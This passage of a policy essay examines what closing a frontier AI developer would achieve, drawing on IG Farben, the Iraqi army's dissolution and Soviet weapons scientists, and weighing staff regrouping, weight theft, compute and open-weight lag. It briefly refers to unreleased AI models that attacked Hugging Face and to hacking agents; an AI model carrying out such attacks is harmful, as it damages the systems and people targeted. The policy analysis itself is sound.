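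An AI regulator would probably also find it easier to check a developer's equipment than what its staff are working on. It could count the chips, but if a court had ordered the company to stop building hacking agents, the same researchers might continue as a "security testing" team. The order would need to define the forbidden activity so that it applied whatever the team was called, and inspectors would need to read internal messages and question staff without warning.

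### The break-up of IG Farben

In 1945 the Allies occupied the whole of Germany and governed it themselves. One of their targets was IG Farben, formed in 1925 when several chemical companies merged. It had built a factory at Auschwitz using prisoners from the camp, thousands of whom died. It also part-owned the company that sold Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers.

An American tribunal tried 23 of IG Farben's leaders in 1947 and 1948. It convicted thirteen of plunder, the use of slave labour, or both, and acquitted all 23 of planning a war of aggression. The longest sentence was eight years, and all thirteen were free by the early 1950s.

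The Soviet Union took control of the IG Farben plants in its zone. The Western Allies divided most of the rest among BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, which had been separate companies before 1925, so the break-up largely reversed the merger. The plants kept most of their staff and customers, and IG Farben's shareholders received shares in the new companies. By the 1970s each of the three sold more than IG Farben had at its peak. The original company survived for decades as a shell in liquidation, which allowed former slave labourers to sue it.

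Several directors also returned. The tribunal had sentenced Fritz ter Meer to seven years in prison for plunder and slave labour, but in 1956 he became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board. Friedrich Jaehne, also convicted, held the same post at Hoechst. Carl Wurster, whom the tribunal had acquitted, ran BASF. A seven-year ban like Alexander Nix's, starting on the day of ter Meer's conviction in 1948, would have expired the year before Bayer appointed him.

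The business and some of its leaders came back, but the successor companies never repeated the worst conduct, the use of concentration camp prisoners. The break-up probably had little to do with this. The dictatorship that had supplied the prisoners was gone, and West Germany had new courts, free trade unions and a free press, so ter Meer could not have repeated his crimes when he was at Bayer in 1956.

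IG Farben's successors did return to a lesser form of misconduct, price-fixing. IG Farben had been at the centre of international dye cartels between the wars, and one aim of the break-up was to disperse its economic power. Splitting the company created competitors, but they still had an incentive to collude. In 1969 the European Commission fined BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, along with several foreign companies, for fixing the price of dyes. In 2001 it fined BASF €296 million for its part in vitamin cartels.

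The victors also wanted German expertise. The United States brought over about 1,600 German scientists and engineers, some of them former Nazi party members, and the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 specialists in a single operation in October 1946. A government that closed an AI developer might similarly be tempted to keep its models and researchers for military use.

### The dissolution of the Iraqi army

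The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 planning to keep part of Saddam Hussein's army. But Iraq's soldiers went home, as American forces had urged them to, and looters stripped their bases. On 23 May, Paul Bremer, the American who ran the occupation, signed Order Number 2 of the Coalition Provisional Authority (2003), which formally dissolved the defence ministry, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and several militias. The defence ministry alone had some 400,000 employees, according to a memo Bremer had sent to Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary.

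The Iraq Inquiry's *Security Sector Reform* reports that Walter Slocombe, who drafted the order, said "the army disbanded itself", and that a British general who served in Baghdad agreed. Slocombe thought the conscripts, many of them Shia, would not come back voluntarily, and that the mostly Sunni officer corps was far too large. He counted 11,000 generals, compared with about 300 in the US Army. *Occupying Iraq*, a history by the research organisation RAND, notes that his figure apparently included colonels and many officers who had effectively retired.

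Some American officers thought they could still have recalled the army. One of them, Colonel Paul Hughes, was in touch with Iraqi officers who had registered 137,000 former soldiers for a promised $20 payment. In an article quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Bremer later used the police to argue against recalling the army. He wrote that the occupation authority had kept the police, but they proved unreliable and Iraqis distrusted them.

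The handling of pay is easier to criticise. The order promised dismissed employees a single payment of unspecified size, and the authority then spent a month debating what to pay the soldiers. It presumed that officers ranked colonel or above were senior members of Saddam's Baath party, and they would get nothing unless they could prove otherwise. In mid-June Bremer told Rumsfeld that about 230,000 officers and non-commissioned officers were out of work. He called their discontent a "significant threat" because they had weapons training and networks of loyal contacts.

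On 23 June the authority announced monthly stipends for most career soldiers, roughly equal to their old base pay. Organised protests stopped at once, and the coalition's intelligence staff stopped listing former officers as a threat. But most of the men still had their weapons, and insurgents were offering young men $100 to kill an American soldier. Nobody knows how many former soldiers accepted, according to *Occupying Iraq*.

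Other plans for the soldiers achieved little. The International Organization for Migration was supposed to retrain them, but it left Iraq after a bomb hit the UN's headquarters in August. The new army would have only 12,000 soldiers after a year, about one place for every nineteen career soldiers who had lost their jobs. In spring 2004 one of its first battalions refused to fight insurgents in Fallujah.

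The coalition paid the stipends late partly because it did not obtain the army's personnel list until mid-June. Before a state announces that it will close an AI developer, it should get a complete staff list and decide whom it will pay and how much.

### Former officers in the insurgency and Islamic State

Critics of the order say it drove trained, armed men into the insurgency. Middle East Forum's *Misguided reconciliation with Baathists*, an opinion article from the occupation years, objects that this explanation became accepted only because it was repeated. The question came up again after the militant group Islamic State seized much of northern Iraq in June 2014.

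In *ISIS in Iraq*, Patel (2015) examined what flash drives captured by Iraqi forces showed about the group's leadership. Of twenty top leaders, nineteen were Iraqi, and about a third of those had been officers in Saddam's army. Many of the former officers in Islamic State had been in their thirties in 2003, so they lost their careers just as they could have expected promotion. The Associated Press reported a similar pattern in *IS top command dominated by ex-officers in Saddam's army* (Dawn, 2015). Officials told the agency that the group had between 100 and 160 veterans of Saddam's forces, mostly in middle and senior posts, including at least four of the seven to nine members of its military council, according to the copy in the Financial Tribune.

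If those estimates are right, fewer than one in a thousand of the 230,000 held such posts. They could still have made a large difference, because the group needed people who knew how to command units and keep them supplied.

Craig Whiteside disputes how much former members of Saddam Hussein's regime shaped the Islamic State. In *A Pedigree of Terror* (2017), he uses captured documents and the group's own press releases to argue that veterans of the wider jihadist movement held the political, religious, financial and media posts, and decided strategy and who could join. In his account, former regime members became prominent in key positions only after 2010. In *One More Time on Saddam and the Islamic State* (2017), Orton says Whiteside's low estimate of their importance to the group's security and counter-intelligence is contested. But Orton sees no trace of Baathist ideology in the group,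 and quotes Whiteside's finding that it recruited such men early for their military experience.

It is also unclear when the officers became extremists. If it happened under Saddam, as Orton has argued, the dissolution gave them a grievance and free time but did not radicalise them. *Saddam's ISIS* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) found no sign in the Baath party's records that the regime sympathised with Islamism. But official records are weak evidence of what individual officers believed, and Patel thinks a religious campaign Saddam launched in 1993 helped younger officers fit into Islamic State later.

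Patel also notes that American forces imprisoned several of the future leaders. The same men might have faced dismissal, a ban on party members in government jobs, prison and a new government that many Sunnis distrusted, so no one can separate the effect of losing an army career from the effects of the other three. The dissolution probably gave the insurgents some skilled recruits, but the evidence does not show that Islamic State would have failed without them.

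### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* describes thousands of former biological weapons scientists with little or no work. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad. In 1992, Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea.

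The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in 1994. It paid for civilian research by teams that had to include weapons scientists. By the end of 2007 it had spent $785 million on projects with about 69,000 participants, according to Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*. That is roughly $11,000 a person. Most participants could stay at their old institutes, where the funders could monitor at least the projects they had paid for.

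*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) tested whether such grants worked by surveying 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. About 21 percent said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12 percent among those who had received Western grants and 25 percent among those who had not.

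The Western grants may not have caused the whole difference. Funders may have chosen scientists who had better prospects at home anyway. Interviewers also told participants that the survey would help evaluate Western aid, so people who depended on that aid had reason to give reassuring answers. But a summary of the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants made no difference. If the difference arose only because grants went to the most successful scientists, Russian grants should have shown some effect too.

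The survey also missed the people who mattered most, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes and the main sample left out all the closed weapons laboratories. Participants who had done weapons-related research were no more willing to leave than the others, which is mildly reassuring about the people it could not reach. Someone who would consider a job in Iran might also have had harmless research in mind, or might never have gone.

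The evidence is stronger on a smaller programme for scientists in basic research. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to anyone who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) compared scientists just above and just below that threshold, who were probably alike in other ways. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the threshold and kept some of them in science. They seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A second grant, for top scientists' research teams, may have made emigration easier, because scientists who kept publishing were more attractive to foreign employers.

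*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), the later version, reports that more than 28,000 scientists received the $500 grants, so the payments cost only about $14 million in total. They were so effective partly because the scientists had almost no other money.

Grants could not stop every leak. Parrish and Robinson (2000) note that Russian institutes could also pass on knowledge by training foreigners, and that in 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The National Academies Press warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American and British atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. On that view, halving the number of scientists willing to share their knowledge would still have left too many.

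Some critics also thought the money did harm. One told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that supporting the institutes had probably undone any good, because they were still weapons institutes. A defender in the same article credited the ISTC with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch. Both could be true, since a laboratory can use a grant to pay for civilian work and spend the money it saves on weapons. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links that decision to the declining political influence of Russian scientists.

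### Specialists, inspectors and institutions

| Organisation | What happened to its specialists | Who watched them | Did the institutions around them change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German General Staff | Many stayed in the army under a new name | Allied inspectors until 1927, inside Germany only | Partly: a republic replaced the empire, but the army kept much of its independence |
| IG Farben | Most kept their jobs, and some convicted directors returned to the industry | Occupation authorities until the early 1950s | Yes, in West Germany: democracy replaced the dictatorship |
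| Iraqi army | Lost their jobs, and most received a stipend | Almost nobody | Yes, but no stable government replaced the old one |
| Soviet weapons laboratories | Many stayed at their institutes, some on Western grants | Western funders and the Russian state | Partly: Communist rule ended, but many weapons institutes survived |

Germany's army and its chemical industry both kept many of their experts, but only the army went back to preparing for a major war. After 1945, by contrast, West Germany's government no longer wanted the work IG Farben had done. The Allied occupation also lasted longer than the inspectors' visits of the 1920s, and West Germany soon depended on its former enemies for protection against the Soviet Union. Too much else differed between the two periods to say which change mattered most.

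The race between developers is the main thing that would survive the closure of an AI company. If the company's researchers joined a rival with the same reasons to hurry, they might make the same mistakes there. Closing a single company cannot change those reasons, but new rules for the whole industry could.

Paying the specialists would also cost far more, because AI researchers, unlike Soviet scientists in 1993, have other well-paid jobs to go to. Suppose a court closed the hypothetical $100 billion developer and offered 1,000 of its researchers $1 million each to stay out of frontier work for a year. The total would be $1 billion, or 1 percent of the company's value, and the court could take it from the sale of the business before shareholders received anything. In return, the researchers could agree to answer investigators' questions and tell the regulator whom they worked for next. Some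 would still refuse, and they might well be the ones most determined to continue frontier work.

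## How quickly an AI developer's staff and models could regroup

OpenAI's staff came close to regrouping at Microsoft in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday the 17th. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed its decision and three directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman had his job back by Wednesday.

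### What Microsoft offered

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. By Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up paperwork for a new company to house the staff (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella testified in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that hiring Altman, his team and many other employees might have cost nearly $25 billion, because Microsoft meant to match their salaries and shares (The American Bazaar). That is about $32 million for each of the 770. He also wanted to keep Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Salesforce was recruiting OpenAI's staff too (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*).

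If Microsoft had carried out the plan, the staff's recovery share would have been close to 100 percent. OpenAI's other investors might have been left with a company that had almost no employees.

But the plan was never carried out. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and many employees probably signed to get Altman back, not because they wanted to work at Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified that Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus" for the board. The episode is therefore good evidence that a rich company can prepare to hire a whole laboratory's staff within a day, but weaker evidence that the laboratory would have worked as well afterwards. The staff were also defying their own board, whereas a government that closed a developer could forbid Microsoft to hire the team.

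The same rescue would be harder now. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026 and was worth $852 billion, about ten times as much as in November 2023. If the cost of matching employees' shares had risen as much as the company's value, it would be about $250 billion. The staff would more likely scatter among several employers.

### How long real moves have taken

Anthropic is the most successful company founded by former OpenAI staff. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left in December 2020, and he and six former colleagues started Anthropic early the next year. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model. Within a year they had trained a model with 52 billion parameters, a little under a third of GPT-3's size. They had a version of Claude, their first product, ready in 2022 but held it back, and released Claude in March 2023.

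Most teams that have moved since then have joined a large company. In a typical deal, the large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its best people without buying the start-up. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a "reverse acquihire" and notes that it often hollows out the company left behind. According to SpaceDaily, companies structure deals this way largely to avoid scrutiny by competition regulators. Britain's regulator still reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger before clearing it.

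| Team | Moved | People | Price | Next comparable release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic | Early 2021 | 7 founders | None | Claude, after about two years |
| Inflection, to Microsoft | March 2024 | Most of about 70 | About $650m | A large language model, after 17 months |
| Character.AI, to Google | August 2024 | About 30 of 130 | About $2.7bn | None of its own, because the team joined Google's Gemini project |
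| Windsurf, to Google | July 2025 | About 40 | $2.4bn | A coding tool, after four months |
| Poolside, to Nvidia | August 2026 | Offers to 109 | $6bn | Too early to tell |

The Windsurf team was fastest because Google already had frontier models and plenty of computers, so the team only had to build a product around them. Microsoft also had the computers, but until late 2025 its contract with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train on its own, so the Inflection team's 17 months probably overstate how long it needed. Anthropic's founders had to rebuild everything and began with only $124 million. If a frontier developer were shut down, its researchers would probably need a few months to become productive at a rival, or a year or more to catch up if they started their own company.

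A developer that expected a penalty could use the kind of deal that Poolside, Groq and Mechanize have made or discussed, although none of them was trying to escape one. Nvidia is paying $6 billion in a deal that includes a non-exclusive licence from Poolside, an AI coding start-up. Poolside's three founders are staying, and Nvidia is investing another $1 billion in what remains of the company. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). Nvidia had already paid the chip designer Groq $20 billion for a licence and most of its team (Goldman, 2026, *After Nvidia’s Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups*). Eight months later, investors valued the rest of Groq at $3.5 billion. In August 2026, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion in a deal with Mechanize, which has only about 35 people (Dina,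 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*).

An AI developer under investigation could license its technology to another company, transfer most of its staff there and pay out the proceeds to its owners, leaving the court a company with few staff and little cash. A court order that only stopped the developer from selling its business might not prevent this, because the developer would still own everything it had licensed. The order would also have to cover licences, agreements to hand over groups of staff, and payments to owners.

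### California's ban on non-compete agreements

Most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer cannot stop its staff from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exception allows people who sell a business to promise the buyer not to compete with it. Since 2024 the ban has applied even if the employee signed the contract in another state.

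California's leading case on non-compete agreements arose from Arthur Andersen's collapse. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in the firm's Los Angeles office, had signed such an agreement. When Andersen sold his group to a subsidiary of the bank HSBC, Andersen would release him from the agreement only if he gave up possible legal claims against the firm. Edwards refused and lost the new job. In 2008 California's Supreme Court held that the agreement was void and refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions.

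American antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing among themselves not to recruit a closed developer's staff. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled a case over such an agreement for $415 million. California's section 16600, which voids most non-compete agreements, would not prevent a legislature from barring named people from frontier work, because the section applies to contracts, not statutes. But it could undermine an offer to pay researchers to stay out of the field for a year, unless the legislature authorised the payments or the researchers formally remained employees during that time. British courts enforce reasonable non-compete agreements, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some London staff not to work for a competitor for up to a year.

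Owners have more reason to fear closure because researchers are free to leave. If the authorities close a developer before it can arrange a deal, rivals can hire its researchers without paying the owners anything, so the owners recover less.

### The weights

After a forced closure, a liquidator could sell the weights, a custodian could seal them, or the court could order their deletion. Someone might steal them before any of that happens. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Frontier developers limit who can copy their weights and watch for large transfers, but the people who run those controls would be about to lose their jobs. This is another reason for a court to take control of the servers before it announces the closure.

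Licences could also keep a developer's models in use after a penalty. Microsoft's agreements give it broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own servers. If OpenAI went bankrupt, federal law would generally let Microsoft keep using what it had licensed. To take those models out of use, a court would need an order that also bound Microsoft, and Microsoft could object that it had done nothing wrong.

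### Computing capacity

Computing capacity is easier for the state to control than weights are, because a data centre can't be sent over the internet. But much of it belongs to cloud companies, which would want to rent it out again quickly. Poolside lost a large cluster of AI chips after it failed to raise $2 billion in six weeks, according to a shareholder letter described in Kwon (2026), *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*. The cluster was to have 40,000 chips (Vested Finance's *Nvidia is changing the way it buys AI*).

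If a court closed OpenAI, its competitor Microsoft could reclaim the computing capacity it had provided. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce capacity from its own AI teams (GeekWire).

Closing one careless developer could slightly speed up the others if they took over its machines. As a rough illustration, suppose five developers have equal computing capacity, a court closes one, and the other four divide its machines equally. Each then has 25 percent more capacity. If the computing used for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, the extra capacity is worth about two months of growth. A court could prevent this speedup by requiring cloud companies, for a year or so, to rent the machines only for serving existing models, but it might have to compensate them.

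A successor that wanted its own machines would have to wait for them. In 2024 xAI said it had installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, which was unusually fast.

### Know-how and investors

A closed developer's trade secrets would still have legal protection, but enforcing it could be difficult. In 2020 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google. He had downloaded files, which left a record. It is much harder to prove that a researcher has used a remembered training recipe, and federal law does not let a judge block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. A buyer of the secrets would have a reason to sue, but if nobody bought them, the liquidator might not think a long court case was worth the cost.

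Investors often back a well-known team before it has a product. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for a new start-up, Discovery Loop, which has hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion in 2025 within months of launching Thinking Machines Lab.

Poolside lost its cluster when funding did not arrive in time, even though the company had experienced founders and faced no penalty. Investors would be more cautious about a team whose last employer had just been closed by a court, particularly if the new company might inherit that employer's legal duties. Most of the staff would find it easier to join an established developer.

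### How far the other developers are behind

Closing one developer removes only the capabilities that no other developer has, which at present amount to very little. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If a court had closed either OpenAI or Anthropic that month, the best remaining public model would have scored just as high on this index.

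Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind either:

| Estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, on the same day | 177 days |
| Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, for the best open-weight model | 6–7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and show how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. Epoch AI calculated the average and compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The last figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is the most relevant to attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Even if a government shut down every developer of closed models, anyone could still download a model about as good at hacking as the best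 closed ones were half a year earlier.

These estimates probably understate what closure would remove. They compare publicly available models, but the leading developers have stronger ones that they haven't released, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Some open-weight developers also train on the outputs of closed models, so they might progress more slowly if the closed models disappeared. The estimates also cover only models, not the rest of what a developer does. For example, OpenAI's rivals could not take on hundreds of millions of its users overnight.

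### Would regrouping make closure pointless?

The argument that closing an AI developer is pointless is strongest for general capability. The staff can legally join a rival the next day, the rival may also get their old computers, and other developers already have models about as good. On this view, a court would destroy a useful company and change little except who employs the researchers.

However, the delay could set the team back considerably. If researchers took six months to find jobs, settle in and restart their work, their competitors would by then be using twice as much computing for their largest training runs, assuming fourfold annual growth. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, are only about four months behind, so the team could lose its whole lead over them. Managers who believe they are in a race for a decisive advantage would take that risk seriously.

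Losing shares is a weaker deterrent than it first appears, because the next employer might match them. If it did, as Microsoft planned to in 2023, the engineer's expected loss in the earlier example would fall from $45,000 to $5,000. Junior and administrative staff would be less likely to get such offers, but they seldom decide whether to skip a safety test.

Owners have more to fear, provided the authorities act before the owners can arrange a deal like Poolside's. They would lose the team without being paid for it, and the computers they rented would go to someone else. The weights would be the main thing left to sell, and they lose value within months as other developers catch up.

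Closure is therefore a real penalty for owners, but a much smaller one for the researchers in greatest demand. It would give the public at most some months in which one group was not training models. Those months would be more valuable if a government used them to write rules for the remaining developers.

### Would the staff land somewhere more careful?

Whether the public would be safer afterwards depends partly on who hired the researchers. Someone who had helped test agents in a poorly contained environment might do the same work more safely at a company with better controls, or more dangerously at one with none. The most careful employers may also be the most selective, which would leave the people responsible for the failure to work at less careful companies.

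Anthropic's history suggests that even a move to a more careful developer has mixed effects. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to give safety more weight, and they have published a great deal of safety research, but they also created another competitor at the frontier. Jacob Coxon, who researched the training of large models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). That is one insider's judgement. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, moving researchers between these companies would change less than the companies' differing reputations suggest.

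In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argues in *Bengio* (2026) that safety work there is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

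Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best reason to stay. Some also speak out without leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. And if only worried staff leave, those who remain are less worried on average. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and half of those 100 follow Bengio's advice. The share working on safety falls from 10 percent to about 5, while the other 900 continue their work. Bengio could answer that the company would find it harder to reassure customers and regulators without the 50 who left, but that would slow it down only if customers and regulators noticed they were gone.

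A forced closure would not have this drawback, because everyone would lose their job at once, including those who had no doubts. But those who shared Coxon's fears might then leave the industry or follow Benton, who was about to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Most of the others would go to rivals, where they might outnumber the safety staff by even more.

A government could influence where former staff go by funding other places for them to work. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build AI that stays under human control. That would employ 200 researchers for one year at $1 million each, if LawZero bought no computers. OpenAI, by comparison, has 4,500 staff. Evaluators like METR need less computing than a developer does, so the same money could employ more people there. Former insiders would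 also be unusually useful to evaluators because they know where a developer's tests are weakest.
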